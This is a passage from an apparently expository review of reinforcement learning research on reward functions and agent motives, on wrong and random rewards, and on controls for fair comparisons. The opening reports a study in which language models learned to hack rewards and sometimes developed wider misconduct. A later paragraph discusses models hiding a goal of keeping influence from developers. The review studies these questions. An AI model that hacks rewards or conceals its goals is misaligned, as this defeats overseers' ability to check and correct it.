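For Olmo 7B, the two seeds differed by 26 or 27 points on the Frame Colleague test, while adding the prompt changed the average by only about 6 points. There were too few runs to tell whether the prompt affected wider misconduct in models that had learned to hack. The averages also depend heavily on this one test. In the first run listed, it accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points totaled across the six tests.

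To test whether rewarding the hacks caused the misconduct, Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the loopholes closed. Among the models trained on documents alone, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more when it could earn reward by hacking. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because the version trained without loopholes had also drifted towards misconduct. Training on the documents had already increased misconduct in Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning. The larger GPT-OSS model's misconduct fell in the condition with both documents and prompt.

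Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models consistently learned to hack rewards but did not consistently become misaligned in wider ways. Both a narrow habit of exploiting tests and a broader readiness to misbehave can earn a reward for passing tests, and which one developed depended on the model and the training run.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Researchers disagree about how reward affects an agent's motives. Some expect highly capable AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward shapes habits of thought that become active in particular contexts, and that the trained system does not aim at reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* repeats his example of a robot that grabs any trash near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash leads to reward, training strengthens whatever in the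 network produced the grabbing, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

In the behavioural selection model, reinforcement learning selects among such patterns. To predict whether a motive will survive training, one works out what an AI with that motive would do and whether those actions would give the motive more influence over the AI. The reward-seeking, power-seeking and habit-driven AIs described earlier could all survive, because each would choose rewarded actions during training.

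The designer's intended motive may survive training less well. If a model can get more reward by ignoring an instruction than by following it, training works against the motive of following instructions. This was true of the models whose prompt forbade the loopholes. Inoculation prompting removes the conflict because the prompt asks for the behaviour that is rewarded.

Besides selection, the post lists other influences on which motive develops, such as how simple the motive is, how quickly it leads to a decision, and what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. Many current models probably never hack in ways that would have earned reward, because they never tried those actions during training. Existing tendencies may also help explain why even random rewards have improved some language models, as the next section describes.

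Suppose a designer trains one agent with a reward for helping a partner and another with a reward for its own score. The three views lead to different expectations about the agents' motives and what would happen if both learned that their rewards had been swapped.

| View | Motives after training | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward becomes the goal | The same, because both want reward | Each adopts the other's behaviour |
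| Reward shapes habits | Different, if training reinforced different habits | Each keeps its habits until further training changes them |
| Behavioural selection | The same or different, since several motives could have survived | Depends on the motive, but an agent that wants reward changes at once |

On the first view, "helpful" and "selfish" would describe what the agents had learned about earning reward, not what they wanted. On Turner's view, the labels could describe a difference in what the agents wanted. The behavioural selection model allows both possibilities, and also that two agents with the same reward function could end up with different motives. A CoinRun agent could not take this test, because it sees only the screen and cannot be told that the reward has changed.

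Developers can run a similar test on a language model by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model whose goal is reward should accept, even if it predicts that the developers will then try to train the tendency out. A model whose goal is to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would reveal that goal. But a model with the intended motives should also refuse, so a refusal is much less informative than an acceptance.

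### Evidence for a motive

A researcher needs some reason to think an agent has a goal before asking which goal it has. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid, that the agent is heading for some square or that it is following fixed rules for how to move given what it faces. The probability of the goal-directed explanation was above 99.9 per cent for a path that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. It was about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

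Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its chosen policy over some alternative once the outcome was guaranteed either way. In a simplified form, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi\right]$$

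Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative, *U* is the value the agent places on the results, and *Y* is the outcome in question. The full definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition, so that side effects don't count as intended.

For example, suppose an agent values getting a coin at 10 and loses 1 for each of the three steps to it. Walking to the coin is worth 7 and standing still is worth 0. If the agent were guaranteed to get the coin anyway, standing still would be worth 10 and it would stay put, so getting the coin was its reason for walking. If the agent instead values reaching the coin's location at 10, standing still is worth 0 even when the coin is guaranteed. It would still walk, so getting the coin was a side effect.

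An observer usually doesn't know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

They apply this test to CoinRun by treating a coin placed directly in front of the agent as guaranteed. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running, so the coin alone was not its reason for going to the end. Agents trained with varied coin positions changed course, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin. This account is somewhat idealised, because the original experiments placed coins at random.

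Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 after instructing it to make a user say "banana". The model stopped steering the conversation towards the word when the user said it unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple", so it was responding to the particular word and not just to any answer.

Another of their cases shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to give the user that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise that the text was dangerous, in which case it had not originally intended to pass on dangerous knowledge. Or the model may have understood the text all along, and the sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm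 than to being helpful.

The same test could help with the driving agents. If a timid agent slows down near other cars, an experimenter could make collisions impossible and see whether it speeds up. The change would have to be visible to the agent, such as a barrier between the lanes, because a fixed policy responds only to what it observes. If the agent sped up, it was plausibly driving slowly to avoid collisions. If it stayed slow, it might have some other reason, or it might not have learned that the barrier made it safe.

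## Wrong and random rewards that left behaviour much the same

In two groups of experiments, agents trained on wrong rewards often did nearly as well at the intended task as agents trained on the right ones. One group used simulated robots that learned from recorded data, and the other used language models that already knew a lot of mathematics. An agent trained on negated rewards would be expected to behave very differently from one trained on the originals, because reversing the sign of every reward also reverses the ranking of policies.

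### Learning from recorded data

Most of the agents described so far learned online, by trying actions and seeing what happened. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps, so it may overestimate an action that isn't in the data and never discover the mistake. To prevent this, offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead outside the data.

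Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with three wrong versions: all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. One task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward at each step is 1 for staying up, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort.

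The table gives average scores over ten seeds for one pessimistic algorithm, ATAC. An agent that acts at random scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The copying agent imitates the recorded actions.

| Task and source of the data | Copying agent | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
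| Hopper, many different policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged walker, medium skill | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium-skill Hopper data, agents trained with any of the wrong rewards outscored those trained with the true one. The data with wrong rewards left out the steps on which the robot fell, but this explains little of the result, because agents trained with the true reward scored 88.1 when the same steps were removed.

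The reward still affected how the robot moved, despite these similar scores. On the same trimmed data, agents with the true reward stayed up for an average of 840 steps out of 1,000, while those with wrong rewards stayed up for at least 997. Dividing the scores by these lengths gives about 12 per cent more per step for the true reward, which probably means that its agents moved faster and fell sooner. Results for a second algorithm, PSPI, suggest the same.

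### How the data can fix behaviour

Agents can learn a task from rewards that contain no information about it. In one example, the task was to reach a key and avoid lava in a small grid. Recordings of play ended immediately if the player touched lava and otherwise ran to a time limit, except that a player who reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The agents trained on the three wrong rewards all learned the same policy and reached the key, while the agent trained to copy the recordings failed.

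The pessimistic algorithm treats whatever comes after the end of a recording as unknown and therefore bad. The agent then does best by following paths that continue for a long time within the data, and in this dataset those paths lead to the key. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

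Here *V* is the expected return from the start, r̃ is the wrong reward, and *c* is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise. A policy that satisfies the condition therefore stays within the data. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, although it comes from the algorithm rather than from a reward for surviving. If every policy that satisfies the condition also does the task well, even a badly wrong reward can do little harm.

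If Hopper's rewards are negated, an online agent would do best to fall immediately, because each further step upright lowers its total reward. In the offline setting, falling leads to outcomes that the data doesn't cover. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying up forever is then worth −100, but ATAC can assign values as low as −200 to unknown outcomes, so falling can look worse than staying up. Random rewards are a weaker test, because they average 0.5 per step and would also give an online agent a reason to stay up.

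The effect depends on the data offering few ways to keep going while behaving badly. It weakened when the Hopper data came from many different policies, because the robot could then hop badly and still stay close to the recordings. In HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so a recording's length doesn't show how good the running was. On a mixture of medium and expert data, agents with wrong rewards did worse than the copying agent. With expert data alone they scored about 93, because staying close to the recordings was enough to run well.

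Some algorithms are less robust than ATAC. On the medium-skill walker data, CQL scored 81.4 with the original dataset and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the researchers removed the falls, so the wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of the low scores.

The same effect appeared in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, where the researchers tested the agents on goals absent from the data. On a peg-insertion task, the copying agent succeeded 58 per cent of the time, while ATAC agents succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward, 88 per cent with zero rewards and 92 per cent with negated ones. But on another task, inserting an object by hand, success fell from 80 per cent with the true reward to 36 per cent with zero rewards. The researchers had changed the simulator so that successful recordings ended with a special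 marker, which gave the agents information about success that the wrong rewards lacked.

The tuning also used some information about the true reward. For each dataset and each version of the reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the algorithm and kept the one that performed best on the real task. They then trained the reported agents from new seeds. This avoids selecting lucky runs, but they could still have selected a degree of pessimism that helped on the real task.

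If recordings of human decisions contain a social bias, a pessimistic agent trained on them may reproduce it. Li and colleagues warn that changing the reward may not easily correct the bias.

### Random rewards in mathematics

Language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning usually receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already studied a great deal of mathematics, with this reward and four substitutes:

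- The majority-vote reward treated the model's most common answer to each problem as correct.
- The format reward paid for putting an answer in a box, whether or not it was right.
- The random reward gave each response a 50 per cent chance of earning 1.
- The incorrect reward paid only for matching a wrong answer that the model itself often gave.

The researchers tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before training, it solved 49.4 per cent of them and wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output.

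| Reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) | Problems solved after 150 steps | Responses with code after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.2% | 47% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.4% | 72% |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 | 73.6% | 86% |
| Random | 21.4 | 65.0% | 82% |
| Format | 13.8 | 71.4% | 93% |

All five rewards raised the score substantially, but the trained models did not all work the same way. None of the rewards were based on code use, so it is an independent measure of behaviour. With the correct reward, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. With the format, random and incorrect rewards, it ended up relying on code far more than before.

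Before training, the model solved 60.9 per cent of the problems where it used code and 28.0 per cent of the others. Using code on easier problems could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also changed the model's use of code directly. Making it begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4 per cent without training. When they changed the format reward to exclude responses with Python, its gain disappeared. The incorrect reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code was not the only useful behaviour that training brought out.

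Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, used code in 92 per cent of its responses but was more accurate without it. The incorrect reward made it use less code, whereas the same reward had made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with the correct reward, and Meta's Llama models usually gained little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. Forcing one Llama model to start its responses with Python cut its score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. A reward's effect on behaviour therefore depended heavily on what the model did before training.

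### Memorised problems and an unsuitable prompt

Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. On a newer set, it completed none and answered only 2 per cent correctly.

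Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only the correct reward brought steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that the apparent success of random rewards came from contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data.

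The arithmetic problems are strong evidence that the gains do not carry over to every kind of mathematics. However, they differ from MATH-500 in type as well as in being new, and a long calculation may not benefit from the same habits as a word problem. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers alone cannot explain. But on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the correct reward had a clear advantage and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

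*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with wrong rewards switches Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving answers it had memorised from contaminated data. This would explain why the model started with a fairly low score despite having memorised many answers.

The low starting score also depended on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made Qwen's base models much worse at these problems, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered the score they had without that format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training on random rewards had.

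### Clipping and results on other models

Neither contamination nor a poor prompt explains how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to each problem, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Random rewards are as likely to raise a response's probability as to lower it, so the average change should be zero.

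GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model, which researchers call clipping. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where *A* is the response's reward relative to its group, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2 and a token's old probability is 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability cannot exceed 1, so only the lower limit can ever take effect. It stops some decreases but no increases, and over many random updates the token tends to become more likely. For a token with a probability of 0.1, both limits can take effect, at 0.08 and 0.12. Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already does most often.

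Shao and colleagues tested this by avoiding clipping in three ways. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although some runs improved or worsened by chance. In their original paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the main explanation and say that the large gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

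Later work disputes how much clipping explains. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's responses more predictable, but that this alone does not improve them. They offer a different explanation of how such rewards could help even without contamination. As evidence that their own setting was free of contamination, they note that their training problems do not appear in Qwen's listed sources, but the test problems could still have been in Qwen's training data.

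The effect also appears in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a saved version of OLMo 2 on random strings of tokens, with a coin toss deciding each reward. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent after 500 steps, but the random strings alone gave a sharply different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training input contained no maths problem and the rewards did not depend on correctness, so the model could not have learned new mathematics from either. The instruction probably brought out a way of responding that the model already had, and random updates made it more common.

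*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and leaves the question open. The evidence suggests that random rewards made models use existing abilities and memories more often, a broader explanation that includes parts of all three. Memorised problems and an unsuitable prompt probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they do not explain why random updates had a consistent effect. Clipping is the best-tested explanation for that so far, at least in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

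### When the starting point outweighs the reward

Many methods for training language models subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as the version of GRPO that Wu and colleagues used does. In a simple case with one choice between responses, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model uses one method 98 per cent of the time and a second method 2 per cent of the time, and the second earns 1 more in reward. If β is 1, the best policy uses the second method only about 5 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. A method the model never uses stays at zero whatever its reward. Random rewards have the same average for every response, so the formula predicts no change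 from them. The gains must come from features of real training that it leaves out, such as clipping.

The starting model should therefore matter most when training is short or keeps the model close to where it began, and when the model already has useful habits that it underuses. The reward can matter more as training continues. Under both the correct reward and the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B sharply increased its use of code in the first 15 steps, and the correct reward led it back towards words only later. A weak starting model can also make a bad reward harmless. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model cannot exploit a flaw in its reward if it never produces the behaviour that triggers the flaw.

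Agents trained online from scratch have no such habits for a reward to bring out, and they collect their own data. Li and colleagues point out that an online agent explores, so its reward must be correct even in situations that a cautious offline agent would never enter. In *Pong*, agents that began by moving at random learned rallies of about seven hits or several hundred, depending on the reward for scoring. If all their rewards had been zero, training would not have favoured either style.

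Even when an agent learns from scratch, the reward can only shape its behaviour through what it experiences. The monster killer, treasure collector and completionist all learned from scratch, but they behaved alike until an exploration bonus led them further into the level.

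## What a fair comparison must control for

If agents trained with one reward take more risks than agents trained with another, the reward may be the cause, but the difference may also come from chance variation in training, unequal skill, the size of the rewards or how the experimenter measured risk-taking. In some settings, it may also come from the agents' partners or from the starting model and data. Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix if the experimenter plans for them before training.

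### Counting runs instead of episodes

Suppose a measure of risk-taking has a standard deviation of 0.10 between the averages of training runs that share a reward, and 0.30 between episodes of the same run. An experimenter trains five runs with each reward, records 100 episodes from each, and finds that the averages for the two rewards differ by 0.10.

If the experimenter treats all 500 episodes per reward as independent, each has a variance of 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.10. The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical size from chance alone, is then

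$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.10}{500}} = 0.020$$

The observed difference is 5.0 times the standard error, which looks conclusive. But all the episodes from one run come from the same policy, so they share the effects of its seed. With *n* runs per reward and *m* episodes per run, the correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}\right)} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.01}{5} + \frac{0.09}{500}\right)} = 0.066$$

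and the ratio falls to 1.5. A t-test on the ten run averages gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the result is compatible with no difference at all. If both groups had in fact received the same reward, counting episodes would still produce a "significant" difference in roughly 55 per cent of experiments.

| Runs × episodes for each reward | Standard error | Ratio for a difference of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
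| 5 × 100, counting episodes | 0.020 | 5.0 |
| 5 × 100, counting runs | 0.066 | 1.5 |
| 5 × 10,000, counting runs | 0.063 | 1.6 |
| 20 × 25, counting runs | 0.037 | 2.7 |

Recording a hundred times as many episodes barely helps, because they come from the same five policies. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 training runs helps much more. Using too few episodes can also give the wrong result. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a comparison of language models whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 examples to 500.

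Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, uses a fuller version of the formula, with extra terms for differences between maps, to plan the number of runs. To detect a true difference δ in 80 per cent of experiments, at the usual 5 per cent level, each reward needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where *V* is the variance of the difference between one run with each reward. In the example, *V* is 2 × (0.01 + 0.09/100) = 0.0218. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 therefore takes 18 runs per reward, and detecting one of 0.05 takes 69.

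Using the same seeds for both rewards can lower these numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that two runs with the same seed share random events, so their results may rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the averages of paired runs would reduce the number of pairs needed from 18 to 9. The benefit may be small when the rewards lead the agents to different places early on, because the shared random numbers then affect different situations.

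The choice of measure also affects how many runs an experiment needs. Reveron-Fonseca trained two types of network on 30 seeds each in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a red ball, then replayed every saved agent three times. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. A yes/no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task would have needed about a hundred, because 76 per cent of its variation came from the randomness of the test episodes. An agent close to the threshold can pass in one replay and fail in the next. The same can happen if a driving agent is labelled "aggressive" when it averages more than five overtakes per race, so the average itself is a better measure than the label.

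### How much seeds matter in practice

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that random seeds alone can produce a significant difference between groups of agents. They trained ten agents to control the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split them into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, and some show larger differences than others, so the exact p-value matters less than the fact that such a split exists. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, and their own, used five seeds or fewer.

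In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing average scores from five runs per game on a set of Atari games gives a false positive more than half of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). One average is nearly always higher than the other, so if researchers ignore the uncertainty, a useless change looks helpful about half of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of runs. This suits comparisons of performance, where one outlier can distort the average, but it is riskier for comparisons of behaviour. If two of ten agents trained with a cautious reward drive recklessly, the interquartile mean may exclude both, even though they are the evidence that the reward doesn't reliably produce caution.

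Practice has improved unevenly. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of them did not discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. The average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. Close agreement between a few runs is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is stable.

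### Algorithm, network and environment

The learning algorithm determines how an agent explores and how it changes after a reward, and the network limits what it can remember and compute. Either can produce a difference in behaviour that looks like an effect of the reward function, or prevent the reward function from producing one.

Henderson and colleagues found that three published implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, gave average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same network size. With another algorithm, PPO, switching from a small network to a larger one changed the return from 2,201 to −1,180. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. DDPG did best on HalfCheetah and worst on the hopping robot, where TRPO came first.

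Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) varied the reward as well in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They compared five networks with different kinds of memory and one without. They trained each with no exploration bonus and with each of two novelty bonuses, under up to four versions of the task reward. Every combination had ten seeds, and all the networks in an environment shared the same settings.

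Only the MysteryPath environment, where the agent has to find an invisible path to a goal and returns to the start whenever it steps off, had all four versions of the reward. In MemoryS13, the agent has to find an object near the start and later choose the matching one, so guessing succeeds half the time. The table gives success rates with the plain task reward, first without a bonus and then with the E3B bonus.

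| Network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% / 18% | 50% / 92% |
| LSTM | 14% / 17% | 50% / 98% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% / 63% | 76% / 97% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% / 34% | 86% / 76% |
| No memory | 6% / 0% | 35% / 50% |

In MysteryPath, the bonus raised success by 46 points with GatedDeltaNet but by only 3 points with an LSTM. In MemoryS13, it raised the LSTM's success by 48 points. An experimenter who tested only one network in one environment could have concluded that the bonus was vital or that it hardly mattered, depending on which they chose. Averages can also hide differences between runs. Many runs in MemoryS13 finished near either 50 or 100 per cent success, so an average of 76 per cent may not be close to any of their results.

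Malegaonkar and colleagues show how much a reward's effect on performance can depend on the network. They mainly measured success, so their results are only indirect evidence about style.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) also looked at the agents' choices. They trained four algorithms with three reward functions in a simple model of the climate and the economy. At each step the agent could make renewable energy cheaper, slow economic growth, do both or do nothing. One function rewarded the agent for staying far from dangerous limits, another did the same but gave a smaller reward when the agent intervened, and the third rewarded it only for reaching a sustainable state or avoiding collapse.

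Agents' policies differed clearly between algorithms as well as between rewards. PPO earned the most under the reward for staying away from the limits and did poorly under the other two, while the two DQN-based algorithms were fairly consistent. The penalty for intervening made DQN agents intervene less often, as it should, but the reward scores that behaviour directly. During the first 50 actions, the DQN agents intervened in the same proportions under all three rewards, so a comparison limited to the start of an episode would have found no effect. Wolf and colleagues used three seeds and based much of the comparison on sample trajectories, so the evidence that the algorithm mattered is more suggestive than precise.

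An experimenter should use the same algorithm and network for every reward, then repeat the comparison with another algorithm. If the difference in behaviour disappears, it was specific to one combination of reward and algorithm.

### Agents that have not finished learning

An agent that has learned very little may keep still, travel slowly or avoid anything new, and any of these can be mistaken for caution. In an extreme case, Malegaonkar and colleagues added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path in one version of the MysteryPath task, and recorded how often two of the networks fell off it.

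| Network | Exploration bonus | Falls per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | None | 0.0 | 0% |
| GRU | E3B | 14.0 | 22% |
| GatedDeltaNet | None | 0.0 | 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | E3B | 7.0 | 63% |

The agents without a bonus had stopped looking for the goal, so their lack of falls is not evidence of caution. They moved at random on squares they knew to be safe until the time ran out. In the runs that the researchers checked for a first success, they never reached the goal in 20 million steps. With either bonus, agents first reached it within 10,000 steps. GRU agents also fell twice as often as GatedDeltaNet agents under the same reward and bonus, so falls partly measure how well an agent remembers the path.

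Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid falling. This is strictly true only if the agent knows the path, which is invisible and changes every episode. Searching for the path was still well worthwhile, because seven falls reduced the total reward by about 0.05 and reaching the goal added 1.

A similar penalty in MemoryS13 did not make agents freeze. The researchers say this is because MemoryS13 has no safe state without a penalty. But their appendix mentions an action there with no penalty, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

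Timidity can also be a passing stage. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a large grid with food, water and predators. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations, they quite suddenly began to travel further, make more tools and balance food against water. If agents trained on one reward reach this stage sooner than agents trained on another, the two groups may behave differently after equal training only because one has learned faster.

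A fair comparison should plot the behaviour measure throughout training and compare the agents only once it has levelled off. It also helps to score every agent under both reward functions, because the measure can level off when agents are stuck, as in MysteryPath, where the number of falls levelled off at zero. If agents trained on reward B earn more of reward A than the agents trained on A do, the A agents have missed better play under their own reward. In MysteryPath, the frozen agents earned 0 under the penalised reward, far less than agents that searched and sometimes succeeded.

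Some experimenters may want to compare only agents of equal skill, measured by something common to both rewards, such as the share of journeys completed. This removes differences in learning speed, but it can also remove real effects of the rewards. A cautious driver may complete fewer journeys because it is cautious, so matching it with an equally successful aggressive driver means choosing an unusual example of one or the other. It is safer to report the comparison at both equal training and equal skill.

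### Reward size and tuning

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it can change what an agent learns. Larger rewards usually produce larger changes to the network. Many algorithms also add a small fixed bonus for unpredictable actions. If an experimenter multiplies the task rewards by ten, the bonus becomes a tenth as large relative to them, and the agent may settle sooner on one way of acting.

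Henderson and colleagues tested reward rescaling with DDPG on HalfCheetah, where agents failed to learn when rewards were scaled to less than a hundredth of their original size. The effects varied with the environment and the network design. A designer who gives a "gentle" agent small rewards and an "aggressive" one large rewards may therefore be comparing a slow learner with a fast one.

Rescaling the two reward functions to a similar size helps, as Tampuu and colleagues did in *Pong*, but it can't make them fully equal, since an agent that rarely triggers a large reward still receives a weak signal. A direct control is to train extra agents on one function at different scales, for example a third and three times the original. All three versions have the same best policy, so any difference in behaviour between them comes from training. Changing the intent should produce a clearly larger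 difference than changing the scale does.

Other settings can favour one reward in the same way, and learning rate is the usual example. Reveron-Fonseca tried three rates for each of two new networks. One did best at the standard rate, scoring 0.62. The other did best at a lower rate, scoring 0.42, compared with 0.31 and 0.12 at the remaining two. Running both networks at a rate that suited only one would have distorted the comparison, and two reward functions can also differ in which rate suits them.

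Malegaonkar and colleagues chose a weight of 0.03 for the E3B bonus after trying several in MysteryPath, then used the same weight for the other bonus and in the other environments. This keeps the design simple, but it favours E3B in MysteryPath, the only combination they tuned the weight for.

Training every agent with the same settings makes it easier to attribute a difference to the reward, but tuning the settings separately is fairer to rewards that the shared settings don't suit. Separate tuning should use the same number of trials for each reward, on seeds that are left out of the comparison, as Reveron-Fonseca did. For each agent, the experimenter should choose the settings that earn the most under that agent's own reward. Choosing the settings that make the aggressive agent look most aggressive would build the expected difference into the experiment.

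### How episodes end and how agents choose actions

Counts per episode depend on how long episodes last. If one agent crashes after 200 steps, having overtaken twice, and another drives for 1,000 steps and overtakes five times, the second has more overtakes per episode but half as many per 1,000 steps (five against ten). A comparison can avoid this problem by reporting rates together with episode length, or by measuring behaviour relative to opportunities, such as the share of slower cars that an agent tries to pass.

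Ending an episode also acts as an implicit reward or penalty, because it cuts off all later rewards and penalties. An agent that expects positive rewards has a reason to stay alive, while one that expects a penalty on every step has a reason to finish quickly, even by crashing. If a crash ends the episode under only one of the two reward functions, the experiment changes the termination rule as well as the reward function.

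A fair comparison must also give every agent the same time limit and the current time step as an input. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, episodes stopped after 32 steps and the reward for picking up the ball fell with time. A network with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a smaller network without it. The gap shrank to 3.3 points when the memoryless network was the same size and received the current time step, so most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from knowing the time. Similarly, a reward that falls with time might make agents hurry near the limit if they can count steps, but have no effect if they can't.

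The training algorithm should also treat the time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. If it treats the limit as a true ending, an agent that survives to the last step learns that surviving brings no further reward.

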